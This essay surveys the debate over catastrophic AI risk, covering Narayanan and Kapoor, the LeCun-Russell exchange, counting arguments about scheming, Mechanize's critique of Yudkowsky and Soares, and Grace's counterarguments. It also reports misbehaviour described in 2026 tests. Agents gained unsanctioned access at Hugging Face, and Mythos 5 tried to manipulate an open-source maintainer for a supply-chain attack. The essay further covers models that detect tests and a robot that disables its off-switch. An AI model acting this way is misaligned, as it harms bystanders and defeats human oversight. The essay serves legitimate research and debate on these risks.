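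Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to keep those capabilities from giving AI systems power. Alignment researchers mostly try to make sure that once a system is powerful, it won't act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what any system can access, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

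Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are better placed than the usual comparisons of intelligence suggest. Our prehistoric ancestors had much the same brains as we do, but we can change the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They predict that AI alone won't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and they believe good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

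Alexander finds the attack on the word "superintelligence" unpersuasive. He cites a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The spoof works against the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea. It doesn't address the point about power, since a machine can surpass humans and still depend on them to keep it running.

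*AI is not normal technology* makes a better objection. If people and their AI are counted as a single unit, every improvement in the AI raises the human score by definition. For some years a strong chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because the machine's speed is decisive. But people weren't held back by a lack of speed in predicting the shapes of proteins, where human efforts stalled at around 40 per cent accuracy and the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90.

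It's also uncertain whether companies will limit the power they give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with a factory. They believe the market will usually punish carelessness too, as it did with self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious company, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because it's hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Harm from AI agents that give advice or manage accounts could be just as hard to trace.

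The break-in at Hugging Face challenges the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, because the agents were still being tested when they gained access that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remedy is stronger confinement and better cybersecurity, which they have always recommended. But the incident shows that a system can gain some power before any customer has decided to trust it.

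### Bottlenecks that a better model can't remove

The April 2025 essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which surprised Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the AI system, which can't remove them by redesigning itself.

Narayanan went further in his keynote, arguing that AI that can build its own successors, humanlike AI, an economic transformation and superintelligence are four separate things, none of which implies any of the others. People assume, he said, that the last three will follow almost automatically from the first. Curing cancer, for instance, requires clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. No intelligence can forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting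 data grow until the forecast is useless. He believes that a surprising number of tasks have such limits and that people have nearly reached them.

Amdahl's law, an old result from computing, shows how much the remaining bottlenecks matter. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Making that third a hundred times faster speeds up the whole job by about 1.5 times. If AI could do 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job would be about 9 times faster, and at 99 per cent about 50 times faster. The law therefore supports Narayanan only as long as people still do a substantial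 part of the work.

That share is most likely to shrink at AI companies. Alexander argues that they are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so little prevents them from immediately using their latest models in their own research. This process wouldn't slow down even if hospitals and courts took decades to change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* confirms that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though it adds that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The programmer Simon Willison discussed a chart showing that daily spending on AI per researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steepest rise began when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending doesn't measure results, but it does reflect intensity of use, which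 is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend. By that measure, the technology diffused through one organization in about six months.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators tested whether AI can yet replace researchers. They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The scientists who had written the papers judged the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the judges, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of one budget unspent. When an automatic reviewer found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

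Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew a machine had written what they were reading and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. The accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledges these problems and its writers' known opinions on the subject. The finding is also about models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have come out since. Narayanan suspects the weakness is more fundamental. He says that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that language models seem nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He allowed for a few counterexamples in mathematics, but more than a few had appeared by the end of the year.

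People outside Princeton also have doubts about self-improvement. In a round-up of reactions called *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that wants to automate work, says that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way. By contrast, AEI's *The coming acceleration* suggests that self-improving AI could shorten diffusion from decades to years. For that to happen, AI would have to help people reorganize their institutions faster, or make reorganization unnecessary. Alexander expects superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, which assumes that it already has considerable power over them.

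Narayanan and Kapoor have become more careful about when their theory applies. In the main text of their September 2025 guide, they write that it holds even if AI improves itself, but in a footnote they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. In his keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause, though he said he wasn't losing sleep over it. Risk advocates could accept the "unless and until" claim, because they predict such a discontinuity. So the two sides disagree less about how AI has spread so far than about whether that history is a guide to the next ten years.

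### Slow adoption and a misaligned system

None of the six steps in the risk argument requires the whole economy to adopt AI. A misaligned system would need computers, money and some influence over people, and it might get enough of these from a few organizations. Alexander says the three that matter most to his group's forecast are the AI companies, the government and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is a reasonable limit, but it means the essay doesn't cover one of the settings where a government under pressure might give real power to a machine it doesn't fully understand.

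One laboratory, or one group of terrorists with AI's help, could also do something irreversible while economic averages stay almost flat. *AI is not normal technology* treats engineered diseases as the most concrete danger of this type, because the AI would need no goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor would address that danger by controlling access to biological materials and equipment. This could stop a person who needs to buy supplies, if every supplier checks its buyers.

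Slow diffusion still helps with step 5. If people keep running power stations and payment systems themselves, a misaligned AI has fewer ways to cause harm and its operators have more time to notice. This lowers the risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 guide that the economic arguments and the safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept either set and reject the other. They base their safety case on a separate claim, that people can control AI without first aligning it and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader who finds the history of electric factories persuasive therefore learns a good deal from it about jobs and growth, but very little about whether a superintelligence would obey people.

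### Resilience or restriction

Anyone who expects superintelligence has good reason to want few developers, since governments could monitor five companies much more easily than five thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit the number of developers "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control. These policies include licences for building powerful models, limits on chip exports and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

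They have several objections to restricting capable models. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and as costs fall, enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. A world that depended on two or three models would share their weaknesses, just as the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s were vulnerable to the same computer worms. Restriction would also leave only company employees with the access that safety research needs. And in their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

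Narayanan and Kapoor place catastrophic misalignment in that controversial category and call it a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because astronomers responded to an uncertain 2 per cent by measuring as fast as they could, and they had seven years before the possible impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risk, but nobody knows how much time there is to do it.

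They propose resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. In practice this means early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against hackers and epidemics. People who worry about existential risk can support all of these measures, because they would help whichever side is right.

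The dispute is over another group of measures, which spread power more widely and include competition between developers and the release of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. But nobody can withdraw an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask that a policy do no harm if its assumptions are wrong, and by their own account open releases may fail that test.

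### Observations that would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is the easiest of their claims to check. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20 per cent behind superforecasters. Its trend line reaches parity in mid-2027. AI that regularly beat trained teams of people using software would refute the prediction, but parity with superforecasters would not. Testing the prediction about persuasion requires experiments in which people give up something they care about. In a controlled study from 2025, GPT-4 usually out-argued human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was trying to convince, but those people had nothing to give up by changing their minds.

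Their broader theory would be in doubt if a company automated open-ended research and its models then improved rapidly at everything, including work that no computer can check. It would also be in doubt if new drugs regularly went from discovery to approval in two years, or if AI's share of working hours rose from a few per cent to half within three or four years. The safety half of the theory would fail if an AI system acquired money or computers and kept them after its operators tried to take them away. By then it could be too late to learn from the mistake, so smaller incidents during testing deserve close attention.

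On the other side, the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that a loop of self-improvement would begin in the next 2 to 10 years. If 2035 passes without one, its central forecast will have failed. If AI does nearly all the research at the leading companies by 2028, and their models become cheaper and faster but no better at judgement or at learning new kinds of work, that would suggest the bottlenecks are real and count heavily against an intelligence explosion. Step 4 would be weakened if highly capable agents worked with valuable permissions for several years and never took access they hadn't been given, though events in the summer of 2026 supported that step.

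In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they were working with their opponents at AI Futures on a joint statement of what both sides accept. They also plan to collect some of this evidence themselves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a non-profit laboratory that will study how quickly AI spreads and what holds it back. The laboratory will regularly repeat the open-ended research test with newer models.

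## The case that ordinary engineering can make AI safe

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what an AI system can reach, whether or not it is aligned. Other sceptics think alignment itself is an ordinary engineering problem. If they're right, developers will correct most of the unintended goals in step 3 of the risk argument while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. LeCun defended this view in 2019 against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

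### The robot that fetches coffee

That year LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American*, "Don't fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others disagreed with it. A reader later saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

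Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, with probability *q*, but the robot has a button that switches off the human first. The robot is certain to deliver the coffee if it presses the button, and delivers it with probability 1 − *q* if it doesn't. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan whenever *q* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

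Zador disputed the set-up because people fight back, which makes attacking them dangerous for the robot too. If pressing the button has a probability *r* of ruining the delivery, the robot should press it only when *r* is smaller than *q*. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

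LeCun accepted the logic but thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it no safeguards. He compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He argued that the robot in the example would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. Its designers would penalize harmful behaviour from the start and could add new penalties later. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to stop it. LeCun expected the second machine to win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

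The safeguard works easily in the toy problem. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering a coffee and loses *C* points for harming the human. If it presses the button, it gains *q* points on average and loses *C*. Since *q* can't be more than 1, a penalty of just over 1 point always makes pressing the button a net loss. But the designer can set this penalty only because the problem contains a single harmful action and the designer knows what it is. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell in the discussion, argued that a real machine would need more exceptions than anyone could list, and that companies would be under pressure to sell it before they had finished.

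LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users for hours a day. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of engineers noticing bad side effects and changing the objective.

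By the end they agreed on a good deal. LeCun proposed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives as problems emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objectives nobody could change. Russell wanted to stop building machines with fixed objectives and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want and so leave alone anything whose value to people is unclear. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. Bengio was hopeful, but worried that as machines become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

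LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because once trained, a system carried out its task without regard to any objective. That was a fair reason to call the dispute premature, but it does not apply to more recent agents that search for their own ways to finish a job.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

Developers train a language model on examples, and whatever goals it has come from that training, not from a written list of rewards and penalties as in the coffee problem. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, researchers who run the blog AI Optimists, argue that training gives developers far more control than risk advocates admit.

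Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. A computer measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers would reduce the error, and changes them all a little. Parents and governments can't do anything like this to a human brain, so they have to reward good behaviour and hope that the right motives follow. Belrose and Pope conclude in *AI is easy to control* that even superhuman AI will remain "much more controllable than humans" for the foreseeable future, and they expect each controllable generation of AI to help control the next. Gyges quotes their essay in a list of technical rebuttals in *Against Doom & Pause AI*.

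Developers benefit from having access to every number in a network, but this access isn't enough to identify which numbers make a model honest. Gradient descent reduces the errors that developers measure, so it has no error to reduce when a model gives the desired answer for a bad reason.

Belrose and Pope's second argument concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. In a report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a "counting argument" for expecting it. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be helpful during training would serve nearly all of them, whereas an honest model needs one of a few specific goals. Because there are more ways to be a schemer, training is more likely to produce one, other things being equal.

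AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies with a parody. A network that has learned to add must answer new sums correctly, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any answer to them, so there are vastly more possible networks of the memorizing kind. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 problems. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible totals, so the number of ways to assign a total to every pair has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the training problems shortens that number by only 4,267 digits. Almost all the remaining possibilities are useless at addition, yet the network learned to add.

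Ordinary training produces networks that work on new cases, even though networks that fail on them are not hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for bad networks and found some that got nearly everything right in training but scored below 53 per cent on new cases, where guessing would score 50. These were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training produced, which scored 98.5 per cent. Gradient descent is much more likely to produce some networks than others, and simply counting the possible networks ignores this. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The answer depends on how you divide up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are that AI schemes or that it doesn't, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of scheming.

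This defeats the crude version of the argument, and some people who accept the conclusion about AI agree. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, went further in a memo that grew out of a draft of the essay, calling the alignment field "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because non-working proteins far outnumber working ones.

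Hubinger and the researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument in the comments on the essay. It gives more weight to simple possibilities, because many different settings of a network's numbers produce the same simple behaviour. Under this weighting, networks should learn to add, as they do. Hubinger and Wentworth argue that the correction still gives no reason to expect honest networks, because a great many simple goals are bad.

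For an engineer, the more important difference between scheming and bad arithmetic is that scheming is harder to detect with tests. Developers can catch a network that has memorized its sums by giving it new ones, but a schemer would pass new tests too, because passing them is part of its plan. One commenter argued that almost every goal is compatible with perfect results in training if the system is capable of scheming.

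Belrose and Pope argue that this talk of hidden goals is confused. In their view, a goal is only a convenient summary of how a system behaves, so a system that behaves properly in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in any sense that matters. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where the dots are nearly always flies, there is little selection pressure for frogs to distinguish the two.

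Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. They fixed this by putting the coin somewhere else in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. One commenter took this as a sign that small amounts of well-chosen data go a long way. That is probably true for faults that developers can think of and reproduce, but the hardest fault to reproduce is one that appears only when a system has, and detects, a real chance to take power.

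Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their main argument refutes one reason to expect scheming, but that alone doesn't show that the probability is so low. They also offer positive reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For example, networks are known to tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must behave very differently when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. But they give these reasons only briefly, and the factors they cite haven't stopped today's models from telling tests apart from real use.

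### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares give three main reasons for thinking that a superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI works like evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who love ice cream, which doesn't help them do that and which nobody could have predicted from the reward alone. Training, they argue, rewards behaviour, and the AI ends up with whatever motives happen to produce that behaviour. As long as the AI has few options, those motives lead it to behave as it was trained to. When it becomes powerful it has new options, as people did when they invented ice cream, and the same motives lead it to behave differently.

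They next claim that the resulting preferences would be alien, complicated, "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to conflict with human ones. People would die as a side effect of whatever the AI was doing with the planet, even if it hated no one. This is the reasoning behind the purple whales in *Are you just pessimistic?*.

The last claim is that people get only one try. At some point, an AI becomes able to kill everyone and to resist correction. Every safety measure has to work from then on, but engineers can test it only before that point, while the AI is still too weak to do either.

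The near-certainty in the book's title depends on all three. Having only one try wouldn't matter much if training usually gave AI roughly the intended motives, and engineers could fix bad motives in the first few systems if people had many tries.

### Four charges from Mechanize

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack all three claims. They founded the automation company Mechanize, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think the company will help destroy the world. They chose the book because they couldn't find a more standard statement of the case. They argue that the book has no evidence, makes no testable predictions and draws a false comparison with evolution, and that there is no sharp line between weak AI and uncontrollable AI.

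Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real models in the book's main chapter on misalignment, which contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink. The book's online supplement does list six real cases, including the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok's "MechaHitler" episode and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that all six cases show human failings. They argue that the cases therefore fit a theory that AI picks up human drives from human writing better than a theory that its drives are alien.

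S.K.'s paragraph-by-paragraph reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post its messages online, which is hard to describe as an ordinary human vice. S.K. adds that if AI does have human drives, making it safe could be as hard as keeping a nation from embracing Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a single superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous without being alien.

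Barnett and colleagues are right on the narrow point, because most of the six cases don't distinguish alien motives from human ones. But this weakens the risk argument less than they suppose. Step 3 requires only that an AI have goals its makers didn't intend, and many human goals would qualify.

**No testable predictions.** Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never foresaw, and it almost never seems to be plotting against them. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plotting, but the pair dismiss the good behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the models to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is one of many motives that could explain the cookies, but nobody takes it seriously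 without a specific reason. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This is consistent, but it means that good behaviour now can't count against the theory, which is a large part of the charge. Another reader objected that some arguments about the future have to be logical instead of empirical, and that "there's no empirical evidence" is a poor answer to a chain of reasoning. This is true of the inferences, but the premises describe how training works, and experiments can provide evidence about those.

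The cookie comparison also has a weakness. People trust co-workers because they have known thousands of other humans, few of whom were poisoners, and because nobody selected the co-worker from a billion variants for seeming nice. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. It can likewise learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly.

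Barnett and colleagues don't say what would change their minds. Gyges, who criticizes doomers for the same omission, would worry more if the technical rebuttals turned out to be wrong for the most advanced systems, or if AI became efficient enough to improve itself rapidly without a huge supply of electricity. Gyges also thinks doomers should have changed their minds once it became fairly easy to convey human values to a language model. Yudkowsky replies that getting an AI to understand human values was never the problem.

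Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy between natural selection and AI training. They compare natural selection to training a program that then trains a network, where surprises are to be expected. Selection can change a brain only through the genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so they think it is more like the way a brain learns, and they write that "you do get what you train for". For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

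Yudkowsky and Soares accept the technical difference but draw the opposite conclusion from it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which could fit into 750 megabytes, and must specify a whole brain. In so little space, they argue, the most compact way to make someone look like a good friend was often to make a person who really cared about friends. Gradient descent is under much less pressure to save space. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. A network of that size has room for a huge number of separate patterns for sounding friendly in different conversations, with no real friendliness behind them.

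Both sides are guessing about which motives gradient descent most easily produces. The larger capacity explains how a model could imitate kindness without having it, but not why that would be the usual result, and the neural networks in the addition experiment also had ample room to memorize. Yudkowsky and Soares call part of their own account of today's models a "wild guess". The moneylending example, however, also assumes a lot. S.K. points out that people raised to disapprove of extramarital sex often have it anyway, and that evolution gave humans a wish for their group's approval, which helps them absorb its rules. An AI lacks that wish unless training happens to supply it. The comparison with evolution is at best a reason to expect surprises. It doesn't show how bad they will be, which anyone claiming near-certain extinction needs to know.

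A long range of intermediate systems lies between an AI that anyone can switch off and one that could take over the world. Barnett and colleagues place Microsoft in the middle of that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They argue that AI will also pass through this middle range, where people will be able to watch it misbehave and correct it. Developers made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand theory of alignment. They released each model, saw what went wrong and patched it.

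In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky defends the claim that humanity gets only one try. He says he never meant that AI must become powerful overnight, or that weaker systems can teach people nothing. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could repair its software by radio from Earth. In 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update meant to help its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. Engineers never regained contact, because the mistake had cut the radio link they needed to fix it. In 1940 the German army took time to come through the Ardennes forest, but France couldn't use that time to rebuild its fortifications. And nobody can find out whether a man is fit to look after a billion dollars by lending him ten, because he knows the difference. A comment under *A non-review of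 "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that people can learn from failure only on one side of the gap, because on the other "failure kills the observer".

This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress makes the problem disappear. There will be a first time that an AI could kill everyone if it tried, however gradual the progress. But Yudkowsky's examples don't show that a first attempt is likely to fail. By his own account some space probes succeed more often than not, and Viking 1 worked for six years. His near-certainty of failure also depends on his claim that AI developers understand their systems about as well as medieval alchemists understood chemistry. That is a judgement about the present state of the science, which could change.

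Several alignment researchers therefore accept that there is a critical first try and ask how much people can learn before it. Lending a man ten dollars reveals little about his honesty, but lending him larger and larger sums, up to ten million, reveals more, especially if he is impatient or bad at judging when he can get away with theft. Systems in Barnett and colleagues' middle range might likewise expose themselves by striking too early. S.K. worries that this would catch only the clumsy ones, and that developers would then patch whatever they had noticed and release a model with the same aims and better timing.

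### What models did in 2026

When Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay, most examples of AI misbehaviour came from staged scenarios or odd conversations. Better evidence appeared the following year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can hack when they have some safety filters off and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during one such test on 28 July. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an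 open-source project. It failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that AISI couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, but called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

AISI returned to that question on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and varied the information the model had. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the scenario was fake, telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test should have made it attack less often. The rate of attacks didn't fall. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It had apparently learned what people value without acting on it,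 which is a problem for anyone who treats a model's good answers about ethics as proof of alignment.

The incident looks a lot like Russell's coffee robot. People gave the system an ordinary goal, and it treated a bystander as a means to that goal. Nothing in the reports suggests that it sought power for its own sake or had a secret plan beyond the challenge, so the incident gives little support to the theory of alien preferences. But LeCun's remark about brakes holds up poorly, because brakes were missing even though nobody involved was stupid. AISI had deliberately removed some to see what the model could do. Anthropic described four other incidents, in tests by one of its partners, where they were missing by accident. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had misconfigured the system and connected it to the real internet.

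Sceptics can point out that these were hacking tests, in which developers ask a model to attack computer systems, and that ordinary users get models with more safeguards. Anthropic also searched its records for similar cases, first scanning for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That supports the claim that such behaviour is rare, although the search relied on Claude to assess its own behaviour.

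Engineers can repair a fault that shows up in their records more easily than one that a model conceals. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of AI to help control the next, and researchers could test whether that help extends to concealed faults. They could hide a fault in a model, ask equally capable AI agents to repair it without telling them what it was, and check whether the repair held in situations the agents could not test. Success would support Belrose and Pope's view, although a planted fault may be easier to remove than one that a model develops during training.

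## Objections to the logic of the risk argument

Someone could expect engineers to miss a concealed fault in a powerful AI and still doubt that the result would be the end of humanity. A number of philosophers and researchers have gone through the risk argument looking for steps that don't support the next one, and few of them are enthusiasts for AI. The longest list of gaps came from inside the community that worries about the risk. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of the technology, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, began by writing out the case as she understood it:

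- Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent.
- Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify what people want, or how to give a system any particular goal reliably. Other goals, such as maximizing a company's revenue, might work well for years and then turn out to be disastrous.
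- Systems with bad goals will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining money and influence.

Grace also described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which makes her objections easier to check than most. Some have held up better over time than others.

### Goals of the dangerous kind

Grace first objects that "goal-directed" can refer to several things. The most dangerous kind of system is a utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score on one fixed scale. It has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, which can lead to conflict even between compatible goals. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied by red cubes, but they are rivals if energy is short and each wants it for their own project.

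No real machine can do all the calculations that perfect maximizing requires, so real systems fall along a range. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is at the far end. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably without looking for a strange new way to do it. Customers may prefer such a robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

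A system with inconsistent preferences does not necessarily become consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix the inconsistency by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

The objection weakens the link between steps 2 and 4 of the risk argument. Commercial pressure may produce AI that pursues goals in a mild sense, while the argument for power-seeking relies on a stronger one. In 2022 Grace could picture an economy in which most demand was for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and in which agents rarely did anything shocking. Companies now sell agents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face found routes that nobody had suggested to them. That makes them much more goal-directed than the tidy household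 robot, but it doesn't make them maximizers, and as far as anyone knows, they had no goals that lasted beyond the test.

Whether an AI has reason to gather resources also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. People plan years ahead but rarely a century, so Grace doubts that companies have much reason to train AI with very distant goals. She allows that such goals might arise by accident.

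### How close to human values is close enough

People disagree about what is valuable, and would probably still disagree after long reflection. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might be no worse a ruler than some other human. Showing that alignment will be imperfect isn't enough to show that it will be fatal. Risk advocates also have to show that the error will be too large, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

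Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component can ruin everything. A future designed without accounting for boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face with no nose looks badly wrong too, but programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave it out. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might likewise forget boredom, but developers don't train AI from such lists.

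This is a good answer to the old worry about an incomplete list. But a program that draws a typical face differs from one that searches for the image that scores highest on a face detector, which can find images no person would call a face. A powerful AI that searches for the best possible future by its own standards is closer to the second program. One reader of Grace's essay also observed that faces are visible, whereas an AI would have to infer values from behaviour that includes people's mistakes. Errors in a face are much easier to notice than errors in the values an AI has inferred.

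Grace's objection weakens step 3 a good deal if training produces roughly the intended motives. She makes an exception for AIs that only pretend to share their makers' values, because their real values could be almost anything, so the objection hardly weakens step 3 if training produces AIs like that.

### One kind of intelligence or two

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make the more ambitious claim that the standard argument is invalid. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

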